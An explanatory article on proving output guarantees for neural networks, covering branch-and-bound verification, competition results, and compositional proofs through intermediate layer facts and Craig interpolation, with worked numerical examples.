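# Proving Output Guarantees for Neural Networks Through Facts About Their Internal Structure

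## What it means to verify a neural network, and why direct proof is expensive

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network behaves as required on every input in some range. Testing can't establish this because it checks inputs one at a time, and a range of real numbers contains infinitely many. A network can pass a million tests and still fail on the next one. A proof covers the whole range, but finding one can take a lot of computation. Depending on the network, a verifier may take seconds or days, and sometimes it never finishes.

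One way to reduce the work of a proof is to break it into parts. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces this approach to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a factorial program correct by proving a small lemma about each instruction and then combining the lemmas. A proof about a neural network's output can similarly use facts about the network's parts, such as how large the values in one layer can grow. Whether this saves work depends on how much computation a direct proof would take.

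Turing had the advantage of knowing exactly what his program had to compute, because mathematics defines the factorial exactly. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can write down such a definition for recognising a cat in a photograph, so verifiers work with narrower properties that people can state exactly.

### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix W, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer takes a vector x and computes f(Wx + b), which becomes the input to the next layer. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when it is zero. In a ReLU network, every layer applies either the ReLU or no activation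 function.

Bollig gives a network small enough to read. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₂)

The output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃. Since h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, the network computes the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then gives a network of the same shape less tidy weights, and it is no longer clear what the network computes. Nearly all trained networks are like this second example.

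A specification has the form "A implies B": every input that satisfies condition A gives an output that satisfies condition B. The best-known example is local robustness, which Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write as

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x) = argmax f(c).

Here c is a particular input, such as one photograph, and ε is the largest change allowed. The specification requires the network to give every version of c changed by at most ε the same label as c, whether or not that label is correct.

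The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers have trained neural networks to issue its advisories. Each network's five inputs are the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A typical specification requires the network to advise a right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left.

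There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues wrote ten specifications for them in *Reluplex* (2017), a paper named after their verifier, and researchers have used the set as a benchmark ever since. The usual version applies four of the specifications to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for 186 problems in total. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some problems never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

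### Splitting into cases and bounding values

Direct verification treats the whole network and the whole specification as one problem. The verifier usually starts by expressing condition B as a number that is at least zero exactly when B holds. For robustness, this number can be the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding the minimum of this number over all inputs that satisfy A and checking that the minimum is not negative.

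Finding that minimum would be easy if the network were linear, but its ReLUs can make it nonlinear. Within a given input region, many neurons are always on or always off, and these act as linear functions. The difficulty comes from the unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. A verifier can treat the two states of each unstable neuron as separate cases. Once it has fixed every neuron's state, the network is linear within each case, and a standard linear program finds the minimum. However, k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 unstable neurons. Most of these combinations never occur for any real input, but the verifier still has to rule them out.

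The alternative to following each case exactly is over-approximation. The verifier passes a whole set of values through the network, layer by layer, and lets the set grow a little at each step to keep it simple. The final set contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. The verifier uses this set to compute a lower bound on the objective. If the bound is zero or more, the specification holds. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be well above it.

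Bollig's small network illustrates both techniques. Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1 and the specification requires an output of at most 1.2. The objective is 1.2 minus the output. The true maximum of the output is 1, so the specification holds by a margin of 0.2. In this region, h₂ equals x₂ and h₃ is always zero. Only h₁ is unstable, because x₁ − x₂ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

The crudest over-approximation tracks an interval for each neuron. Here h₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the output could reach 2 and the lower bound on the objective is −0.8, which is too loose to settle whether the guarantee holds. Intervals lose the fact that h₁ can be large only when x₂ is small. A linear bound keeps part of this relationship. On this range the ReLU never rises above the straight line ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1), so the output is at most ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½, which is at most 1.5. This improves the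 lower bound on the objective to −0.3, which is still negative.

The next step is to split on h₁. The output is exactly x₁ when h₁ is on and exactly x₂ when it is off. Neither input can exceed 1, so the objective is at least 0.2 in both cases, which completes the proof. If the specification had required an output of at most 0.9, the same split would have revealed a counterexample at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

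### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers alternate between the two techniques in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute a cheap lower bound on the objective over the whole region. If it is zero or more, stop: the specification holds.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
3. Compute a new bound for each subproblem. It is usually tighter, because the verifier no longer has to approximate the chosen neuron.
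4. Discard every subproblem whose bound is now zero or more, and go on splitting the rest.

The procedure ends when no subproblems remain, which proves the specification, or when a subproblem with no unstable neurons has a negative minimum. The input that gives that minimum is a counterexample. Good bounds let the verifier discard a subproblem early, along with all the cases it would split into. When a network has only a few inputs, as ACAS Xu does, the verifier can also split the input region instead of neurons.

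Much recent progress has come from tighter bounds and less wasted work. Zhou and colleagues noticed that a standard search discards what it has proved in a finished branch. Suppose the verifier has proved the specification for the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. If z₁ and z₃ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", this means z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, and the verifier can add that inequality to every other subproblem to tighten its bounds. So even a direct verifier proves and reuses small facts about the network's internals, although it finds them during the search.

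### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if it always settles the question, given enough time and memory. Over-approximation alone is sound but incomplete, and it often answers "unknown". Branch and bound on a ReLU network is both sound and complete, because the number of neurons to split is finite. Even a complete verifier answers "unknown" if it runs out of time.

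These definitions describe algorithms, and the programs that implement them can have bugs. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, the second- and third-placed tools gave none, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94.

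Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which introduces a small rounding error at almost every step. Manino and colleagues give an example with the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and a slightly smaller value at an input slightly above 15. They report that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs about idealised networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) also found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another.

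For now, proofs about neural networks nearly always apply to an idealised network rather than the code that runs. Verifying the code itself would address this, but when Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the tools returned a correct verdict in 11% of cases on average and an incorrect one in 3%.

### What NP-completeness implies

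Verifying a ReLU network exactly requires determining whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input for which the output violates the guarantee. This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling, routing and logic problems.

Verification is hard in general because a ReLU network can encode logic. In 3-SAT, the standard hard problem, the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause, such as "p or not-q or r", is true. Let inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. The neuron max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r) is then zero if the clause is true and one if it is false. One neuron per clause, plus two per variable to rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, encode the whole problem in a single hidden layer. For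 a suitable specification, an input that satisfies the formula is a counterexample. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every instance of 3-SAT quickly.

That is a statement about the worst case, and it does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of such encodings, with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools solved all 100 problems. In practice, the computation required depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons and the looseness of the bounds, which in turn depend on the input region and on how the network was trained. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, isolates the effect of unstable neurons by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more of them, which makes the same specification harder to prove. The two best tools still solved all 120 of these problems, but the third-placed tool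 solved 78%.

Some stronger hardness claims assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT requires exponential time. This hypothesis is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". We can therefore no longer argue that verification must take exponential time because 3-SAT does. The NP-completeness result still holds because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Whether P equals NP is still open, so nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm that verifies every network, but nobody has found one either.

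### What direct verifiers can do now

VNN-COMP is the best public measure of direct verification. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in its main track. The tool α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 problems, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In 2026 the main track grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of them (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

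A newcomer, Vibecheck, took second place in 2026 with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Ladner and colleagues also report on a deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and computes bounds but never splits. It solved 46%, so roughly half of the competition needs no branch and bound.

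In earlier contests, verifiers often complemented one another. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* reports that in 2022, the tools nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not. The top verifiers complement one another less today. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its results on six of them show how much difficulty varies.

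| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
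| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks once took days but is now routine. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and PyRAT solved each of the first 45 in less than three seconds, not counting start-up.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, but there were only 18, and some of them allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many parameters, yet the same tool failed on more than a third of their problems. They are also heavily simplified, with two or three layers and three attention heads. Transformers contain operations other than the ReLU, such as softmax and products of two computed values, which are harder to bound tightly. The percentages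 for the transformers and the two residual-network benchmarks somewhat understate the tools' performance, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed all three benchmarks, removed images that a basic bounding method could already verify.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but this result may be unreliable. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and a false proof on this benchmark would probably go unnoticed because its makers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample.

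The scores do not show whether time or memory is the limit, because the organisers award zero points for a timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown". The clearest evidence on time comes from a benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed in 2026. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness problems for each of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out.

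The timeout rate varied considerably between networks. On one CIFAR-10 task, widening the network raised it from 6.6% to 14.3%. The wider network was more accurate on ordinary images (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier could certify a correct and robust answer on fewer images (60.3% against 66.0%). The extra timeouts could account for that whole drop, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to prove robust.

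Memory also limits verification, especially of deep residual networks. Tools that bound many subproblems at once on a graphics card must fit them all in the card's memory, which was 24 gigabytes on the machine most 2026 entrants chose. Manino and colleagues put the current limit at a few million neurons.

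## How an intermediate fact splits a proof in two

Cut a network at one of its hidden layers. The front half turns an input x into a list of values v at that layer, and the back half turns v into the output. Now take a statement S about v, for example "the first neuron is at least 2". If every input that satisfies A produces values that satisfy S, and all values that satisfy S lead to an output that satisfies B, then the specification holds. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as a rule of inference:

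(A ⇒ S) and (S ⇒ B), therefore (A ⇒ B).

Each premise is a verification problem about a shorter network. Proving A ⇒ S doesn't involve the weights in the back half, and proving S ⇒ B doesn't involve the inputs. The only technical condition is that v must include every value that passes from the front half to the back. In a residual network, this includes values carried across the cut by shortcut connections, which skip some of the layers.

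### How much freedom there is in choosing S

Two sets limit the choice of S. The reachable set contains every v that some input satisfying A produces. The safe set contains every v from which the back half computes an output satisfying B. The premise A ⇒ S holds exactly when S contains the reachable set, and S ⇒ B holds exactly when S lies inside the safe set. So S can be any set between the two.

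An S that satisfies both premises exists exactly when the specification is true. If the specification is true, the reachable set lies inside the safe set, and either set can serve as S. If it is false, some input in A produces a v outside the safe set, so no S can satisfy both premises.

A suitable S therefore exists whenever the guarantee holds, but it can be hard to find. The reachable set of a ReLU network can consist of an enormous number of flat-sided pieces, and so can the safe set. Computing either one exactly may take as much work as a direct proof. A useful S has to contain the reachable set and lie inside the safe set, yet be simple enough to write down and reason about. The difficulty also depends on where the proof is cut. Close to the input, A ⇒ S is easy to prove but S ⇒ B is almost the original problem, and the reverse is true close to the output.

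### A worked example

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

- a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
- y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c

Let A be the condition that x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between −2 and −1. Let B be the condition that y₁ > y₂. We cut the network after the first hidden layer, so v consists of a and b.

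In the front half, x₁ − x₂ lies between 2 and 4, so a is always on and has the same range. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so b is unstable, with a value between 0 and 1. The intermediate fact S is therefore that a is in [2, 4] and b is in [0, 1].

The back half of the proof uses only S, not x₁ or x₂. The input to c is smallest when a = 2 and b = 1, which gives 0.8, and largest when a = 4 and b = 0, which gives 2. So c is always on. The input to d lies between −2 and −0.9, so d is always off. The outputs are then y₁ = c, which is at least 0.8, and y₂ = −c, which is at most −0.8. This proves B.

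Although b is unstable, the proof doesn't treat "b on" and "b off" as separate cases, because the back half uses only the fact that b is at most 1.

In a network this small, we can also work out the two limiting sets. The reachable set is a triangle in the (a, b) plane with corners (2, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 1). The safe set is the region where a > 0.4b. In that region c is on and d is off, so y₁ exceeds y₂. Everywhere else c is zero, so y₁ cannot exceed y₂. The rectangle S contains the reachable set and lies inside the safe set, and there is plenty of room between the two.

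S is still an over-approximation, with twice the area of the triangle. No input in A reaches its corner (2, 1), which gave the bound of 0.8. The true minimum of c is 1, so y₁ always exceeds y₂ by at least 2, but the proof through S only guarantees a difference of 1.6. If B had required a difference of 1.8, the proof would have failed even though the specification was true. Adding the inequality b ≤ a − 2 to S would cut off the unreachable corner and repair the proof.

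Both steps used interval arithmetic, which applies the composition rule at every layer with a box as the intermediate fact. Interval arithmetic alone proves the specification here, but on harder problems, boxes at every layer lose too much precision. The alternative is to split the proof at only one or two layers and reason more exactly in between. The verifier CoVeNN splits proofs this way, using bounds on a layer's values.

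### Why a cut can save work

Suppose a network has 20 unstable neurons before the cut and 20 after it. Case-splitting on the whole network may have to check every combination of their states, up to 2⁴⁰ or about 1.1 trillion cases. With a suitable S, the proof of A ⇒ S needs at most 2²⁰ cases and the proof of S ⇒ B at most another 2²⁰, for a total of at most about 2.1 million.

S reduces the work because it lets the verifier analyse the back half once for all of the million cases in the front half, rather than once for each case.

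These numbers are worst cases for one method, not lower bounds on the work verification requires. A good direct verifier that uses branch and bound might finish the same network after a few thousand cases. The count also leaves out the work of finding S, which may take many failed attempts.

A loose S can also make the back half harder. S normally contains some values that no input in A produces, and these values can make a stable neuron unstable. If the number of unstable neurons behind the cut rises from 20 to 30, that half alone has up to a billion cases. This is still about a thousand times fewer than 2⁴⁰, but if the number rises to 40, the split saves nothing.

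### Lemmas in logic

Lemmas shorten mathematical proofs for the same reason. In the formal proof systems that the logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s, the rule that allows a proof to use a lemma is called "cut". In its simplest form, it combines proofs of A ⇒ C and C ⇒ B into a proof of A ⇒ B. Gentzen showed that a mechanical procedure, cut elimination, can turn any proof with lemmas into a proof without them.

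A proof without lemmas can be much longer, because it has to repeat an argument in full wherever the original proof cited its conclusion. In propositional logic, where every variable is either true or false, the new proof can be exponentially longer than the original. In first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", its length can grow faster than any fixed number of stacked exponentials.

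For some statements, a good lemma makes the proof astronomically shorter. Cut elimination doesn't show whether typical neural network specifications are among them, or how to find the lemma. The advantage over direct verification is also smaller than the advantage over lemma-free proofs, because direct verifiers such as Zhou and colleagues' already reuse small lemmas of their own.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning about software

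Software engineers use a similar strategy called assume-guarantee reasoning. They check each component of a system on the assumption that its surroundings behave in a stated way, then check that the surroundings do behave that way. The composition rule is a simple case, in which we prove that the front half guarantees S and assume S when checking the back half.

Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, describes the equivalent for a program that runs one piece of code and then another. An "intermediate assertion" is a condition that always holds when the first piece ends and guarantees that the second runs correctly. Rümmer's example is a program that computes Fibonacci numbers with two variables, which start at a = 0 and b = 1. Each round of its loop copies b into a and stores the sum of the old values in b. The goal is to prove that the result, a, is not negative.

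For a run of two rounds, the assertion b ≥ 1 after the first round is enough, because the second round copies b into a. It leaves out the rest of the program's state, including the loop counter and the value of a. The assertion a ≥ 0 is also true at that point, but it doesn't help, because it allows a state with a = 0 and b = −1, from which the second round sets a to −1.

Feed-forward networks are simpler than most software in that values only flow forwards, so there is no danger of a circular argument in which two components each rely on the other's guarantee. But a program loop runs the same code every time, so a single assertion, called a loop invariant, can cover any number of rounds. A network's layers have different weights, so a proof with several cuts generally needs a new S at each one.

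### Craig interpolation

Unlike an ordinary lemma, S can refer only to the values at the cut. Lemmas with this restriction have a well-developed theory, which began with a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1957. Craig's theorem implies that if two statements contradict each other, there is a third statement, called an interpolant, that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only the vocabulary the first two share.

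For a network, the front statement is "x satisfies A, and the front half turns x into v", and the back statement is "the back half turns v into an output that violates B". The two contradict each other exactly when the specification is true, and they share only v and the symbols of arithmetic. An interpolant is therefore the same thing as a usable S.

*Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter, 2025) explains why interpolants exist in the propositional case. The construction starts with the front statement and removes, one at a time, the variables that do not occur in the back statement. To remove a variable p, it takes two copies of the statement, one with p set to true and one with p set to false, and joins them with "or". The result follows from the original statement and still contradicts the back statement, which does not depend on p. Once all the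 unshared variables are gone, the remaining formula is an interpolant. The construction always works, but each removal can double the length of the formula.

An implication usually has several interpolants. Koopmann and colleagues give the example of "p and q and r", which implies "if s, then p or q". Up to logical equivalence, this implication has exactly four interpolants, which use only the shared variables: "p and q", "p", "q", and "p or q". In propositional logic, there is always a strongest interpolant and a weakest one. Their counterparts in a network are the reachable set and the safe set.

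### Reading an interpolant off a refutation

Solvers usually derive a contradiction from the two statements combined and extract the interpolant from this refutation, rather than construct it by removing variables. For linear inequalities, Rümmer bases this on Farkas' lemma, a classical result in linear programming. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each by a nonnegative number and add them so that all the variables cancel and an absurdity such as 0 ≤ −2 remains. The multipliers, called Farkas coefficients, are a complete refutation.

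We can try this on the worked example, in the case where b is on. The front statement then contains a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂, along with the limits on the inputs. The refutation needs only two of these limits, 0 ≤ x₁ − 1 and 0 ≤ −x₂ − 1. The back statement says that the output violates B, which we know happens only if 0 ≤ 0.4b − a. The solver refutes the combination as follows:

1. Multiply 0 ≤ x₁ − 1 by 0.6.
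2. Multiply 0 ≤ −x₂ − 1 by 1.4.
3. Add both to 0 ≤ 0.4b − a, and replace a and b by their definitions.
4. Both x₁ and x₂ cancel, which leaves 0 ≤ −2.

The interpolant is the sum of the front statement's contributions alone. Steps 1 and 2 give 0 ≤ 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂ − 2, which is a − 0.4b ≥ 2 in terms of a and b.

This single inequality can serve as S. It holds on the whole reachable triangle and rules out every violation, since a violation needs a ≤ 0.4b. It is also simpler than the rectangle we chose by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ cannot appear in it. The back statement does not contain them, so if they cancel in the total, they must already cancel among the front statement's contributions.

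ReLUs add case splits to the refutation. When a solver splits on a neuron, it obtains one interpolant per case and joins them with "or" if the neuron is in the front half, or with "and" if it is in the back half. In the example, the case where b is off gives a − 0.4b ≥ 2 again, so joining the two cases changes nothing. The same method extends to several cuts through a "sequence interpolant", a chain of statements in which each one, together with the next part of the problem, implies the one after it. For a network, this means one intermediate fact per cut.

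### Why interpolants can be very large

In most networks the cases give different inequalities, and a refutation with a million cases can produce a formula with a million parts. Koopmann and colleagues prove that for analytic tableaux, a proof system that works by systematic case-splitting, the interpolant is at most proportional in size to the refutation and can be extracted in polynomial time. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, an introduction to cut elimination, likewise describes interpolants as linear in the size of a cut-free proof but potentially very large compared with the statement it proves. The interpolant may therefore still be very large, because the refutation itself may be exponentially long.

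According to Koopmann and colleagues, every known interpolation algorithm for propositional logic produces interpolants of exponential size in the worst case, and researchers widely conjecture that no polynomial bound on interpolant size exists. Proving this conjecture would prove that P is not equal to NP, so a proof is probably a long way off. The main evidence for the conjecture is Daniele Mundici's theorem that, if small interpolants always existed, small circuits could solve every problem whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short, checkable proofs. Most complexity theorists consider such circuits very unlikely to exist.

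A short refutation may not make its interpolant easy to compute either. *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) covers proof systems in which an algorithm can extract an interpolant from a proof in time polynomial in the proof's length. Cut-free systems have this property, and so does resolution, the system behind most solvers for propositional logic. Some stronger systems lack it if certain conjectures in cryptography are true.

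The size of an interpolant also depends on the language it is written in. Rümmer describes a family of problems about whole numbers, one for each n, in which the only interpolant is a list of n divisibility conditions. Since n takes only a few digits to write, this list is exponentially longer than the problem. If the language includes integer division, one short inequality can replace the list. For networks, this suggests that whether a manageable S exists can depend on whether it is described with boxes, general linear inequalities or on/off patterns.

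A more basic limitation is that a solver extracts the interpolant from a finished refutation, and refuting the front and back statements together already proves the specification. Interpolation therefore can't reduce the work of that first proof. It becomes useful when the solver refutes an easier problem and the interpolant covers more than the case the solver checked.

### Building S from failed counterexamples

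Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, apply this idea to networks whose weights and activations are almost all −1 or 1. Such a network translates exactly into a propositional formula, and a SAT solver can then search for values that make the formula true. They split the formula into a "generator", which describes the permitted changes to an image and the first block of layers, and a "verifier", which describes the remaining layers and the condition that the network gives the wrong label. The two parts share only the outputs of the first block, each of which is a single bit.

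The procedure is a loop:

1. Find a permitted change to the image and the hidden bits it produces. If there are none left, stop: the network is robust on this image.
2. Fix those hidden bits and check whether the verifier part has a solution. If so, stop: the change is a counterexample.
3. If not, ask the solver for an unsatisfiable core, which here is a subset of the hidden bits that is already enough to rule out a wrong label.
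4. Forbid every hidden pattern that agrees with the current one on that subset, and return to step 1.

Step 2 is easy because the hidden bits determine everything the network computes after them. Step 3 reduces the number of patterns left to check. The first block in the experiments has 200 neurons. If 30 of its bits are enough to guarantee the right label, the loop can rule out all at once the 2¹⁷⁰ patterns that share those 30 bits.

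When the loop ends with a proof, it has also built an intermediate fact, S, that nobody had to guess in advance. S is the statement that the hidden bits match at least one of the collected subsets. Every permitted change satisfies S, because the generator has no solutions left, and every pattern that satisfies S leads to the right label.

Narodytska and colleagues compared the loop with a SAT solver run on the whole formula. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with photographs in the background. From each dataset they took 200 correctly classified images and allowed every pixel to change by at most 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. Each problem had a time limit of 300 seconds. The table gives the number of problems solved, with the average time per solved problem in brackets.

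| Images | Largest change | Whole formula | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 (77 s) | 171 (34 s) |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 (78 s) | 181 (35 s) |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 (80 s) | 188 (36 s) |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 (57 s) | 197 (14 s) |
| Rotated | 3 | 193 (62 s) | 198 (14 s) |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 (63 s) | 198 (14 s) |
| Photo background | 1 | 191 (18 s) | 191 (13 s) |
| Photo background | 3 | 107 (44 s) | 119 (45 s) |
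| Photo background | 5 | 104 (49 s) | 116 (47 s) |

The loop solved 1,559 of the 1,800 problems, and the plain solver solved 1,528. The loop was usually faster, and on the rotated digits it was more than four times as fast, although the averages cover slightly different sets of problems. On plain MNIST, the loop solved fewer problems than the plain solver at every setting.

Solving a problem means finding either a proof or a counterexample, and Narodytska and colleagues report the proofs separately only for the images with photographs. On those images, the loop solved 24 more problems than the plain solver, with 22 more counterexamples but only two more proofs of robustness (163 against 161). On this evidence, splitting the formula helped find counterexamples much more than it helped prove robustness.

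### Generalising from a single input

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, start from an even easier problem. They take one input, such as a patient's medical data, and the class the network assigns to it. The statement "the input is exactly this one, and the network gives it a different class" is false, and refuting it requires little more than running the network. The interpolant between the two parts of that statement is a condition on the input features, and every input that satisfies it provably gets the same class as the original.

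This method cuts at the input layer, so the interpolant describes a region of inputs instead of hidden values. The region can have slanted sides, so it can express relationships between features. On a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack, the method found conditions that combine age with cholesterol or blood pressure. It needed one solver call and 0.04 seconds per patient, while a method that widens an interval for each feature separately needed about 40 calls and 0.53 seconds. Neither method's regions generally contained the other's.

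Interpolants for the same network can vary greatly in size. On MNIST, Labbaf and colleagues used five algorithms to extract interpolants for a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, each taking about ten seconds per image. Three of the algorithms gave formulas with 209 inequalities on average. The algorithm designed to give the weakest interpolants, which cover the most inputs, averaged 67,330. The one designed to give the strongest averaged 927, but its formulas still fixed every pixel to its original value, so they covered only the original image.

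Simplifying the formulas afterwards worked well on the small medical network, where it reduced one set from 51 inequalities to about 4. This took 17 seconds per patient. On MNIST, nearly all attempts to simplify the full explanations ran out of time. Running time hardly increased with the number of pixels, but it rose steeply as Labbaf and colleagues added hidden layers.

In a follow-up, *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) address the problem with depth by using each neuron's on/off state on the original input. They can guide the solver to try this state first, which keeps the proof correct and in practice gives more general regions in less time. They can also fix a neuron in this state, which removes a case split. The proof then covers only inputs for which the neuron is in that state, so they add this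 condition to the final region. For example, if the input to a neuron is 2x₁ + x₃ and the neuron is on, the region acquires the condition 2x₁ + x₃ > 0.

Fixing too many neurons makes the region very small. To choose which ones to fix, Kolárik and colleagues search for a similar input that the network classifies differently. They fix the neurons whose states are the same for both inputs and leave the rest free. They report that this guidance alone made the solver orders of magnitude faster, and that the method handles deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not. The resulting formulas are still large and complex.

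Neither paper tries to prove a specification chosen beforehand. The solver determines the shape of the region, so a proof that used the region would need a separate check that it contains all the inputs in A. Kolárik and colleagues also ran a small experiment that is closer to the composition rule. They treated the layers of a network as successive steps of a program and had a tool search for relationships between the neurons in each layer. When some neurons were fixed, the tool solved problems that it had otherwise run out of time on.

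### When S fails

If both premises hold, the specification is true. If one fails, the specification may still be true, because S may be a poor choice of intermediate fact.

If A ⇒ S fails, the verifier has a real input that satisfies A but whose hidden values violate S. In the worked example, we might choose "a is on and b is off" as S, since it guarantees y₁ > y₂. The input x₁ = 2, x₂ = −1 satisfies A but turns b on, so A ⇒ S is false. Yet the network's outputs on this input are 1.3 and −1.3, as B requires. Running the whole network on such an input takes little compute and occasionally reveals a real violation of B, but a pass on one input doesn't show that B holds for the others.

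If S ⇒ B fails, the counterexample is a list of hidden values, and there may be no input in A that produces it. For example, when we try to use the rectangle to prove a difference of 1.8 between the outputs, the verifier returns a point near the corner (2, 1), which lies outside the reachable triangle. In a large network, checking whether any input in A produces a given list of hidden values is itself a verification problem.

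Gopinath and colleagues ran into the first kind of failure on ACAS Xu. They looked for patterns of active neurons, learned from data, that could serve as S for three specifications. For two of the three, A ⇒ S was false: the best pattern covered only 5,276 of 7,618 sample inputs in A in one case and 256 of 441 in the other. They proved both specifications anyway by dividing A into smaller regions and checking each one.

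A verifier that tries only one S is therefore sound but incomplete, and if that attempt fails, it can only return "unknown". To settle the question, it has to keep improving S, as the loop for binarized networks does, or go back to direct verification.

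## Bounds on the values in a layer

The simplest intermediate fact is a lower and an upper bound on each neuron in a layer. Together the bounds form a box, like the rectangle that served as S in the worked example. A box takes little computation and memory, and nearly every verifier accepts one as an input condition. However, it doesn't capture how the neurons vary together, and some proofs depend on that.

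### Carrying a box through a layer

Suppose we have a box for one layer and want a box for the next. Each neuron in the next layer starts with a weighted sum of the values before it. To find the smallest possible sum, we take the lower bound of every value with a positive weight and the upper bound of every value with a negative weight. The largest sum uses the opposite choices. For example, if v₁ lies in [0, 1] and v₂ in [2, 3], then 2v₁ − v₂ lies between −3 and 0. The ReLU then replaces negative bounds with zero, so this neuron outputs zero throughout the box.

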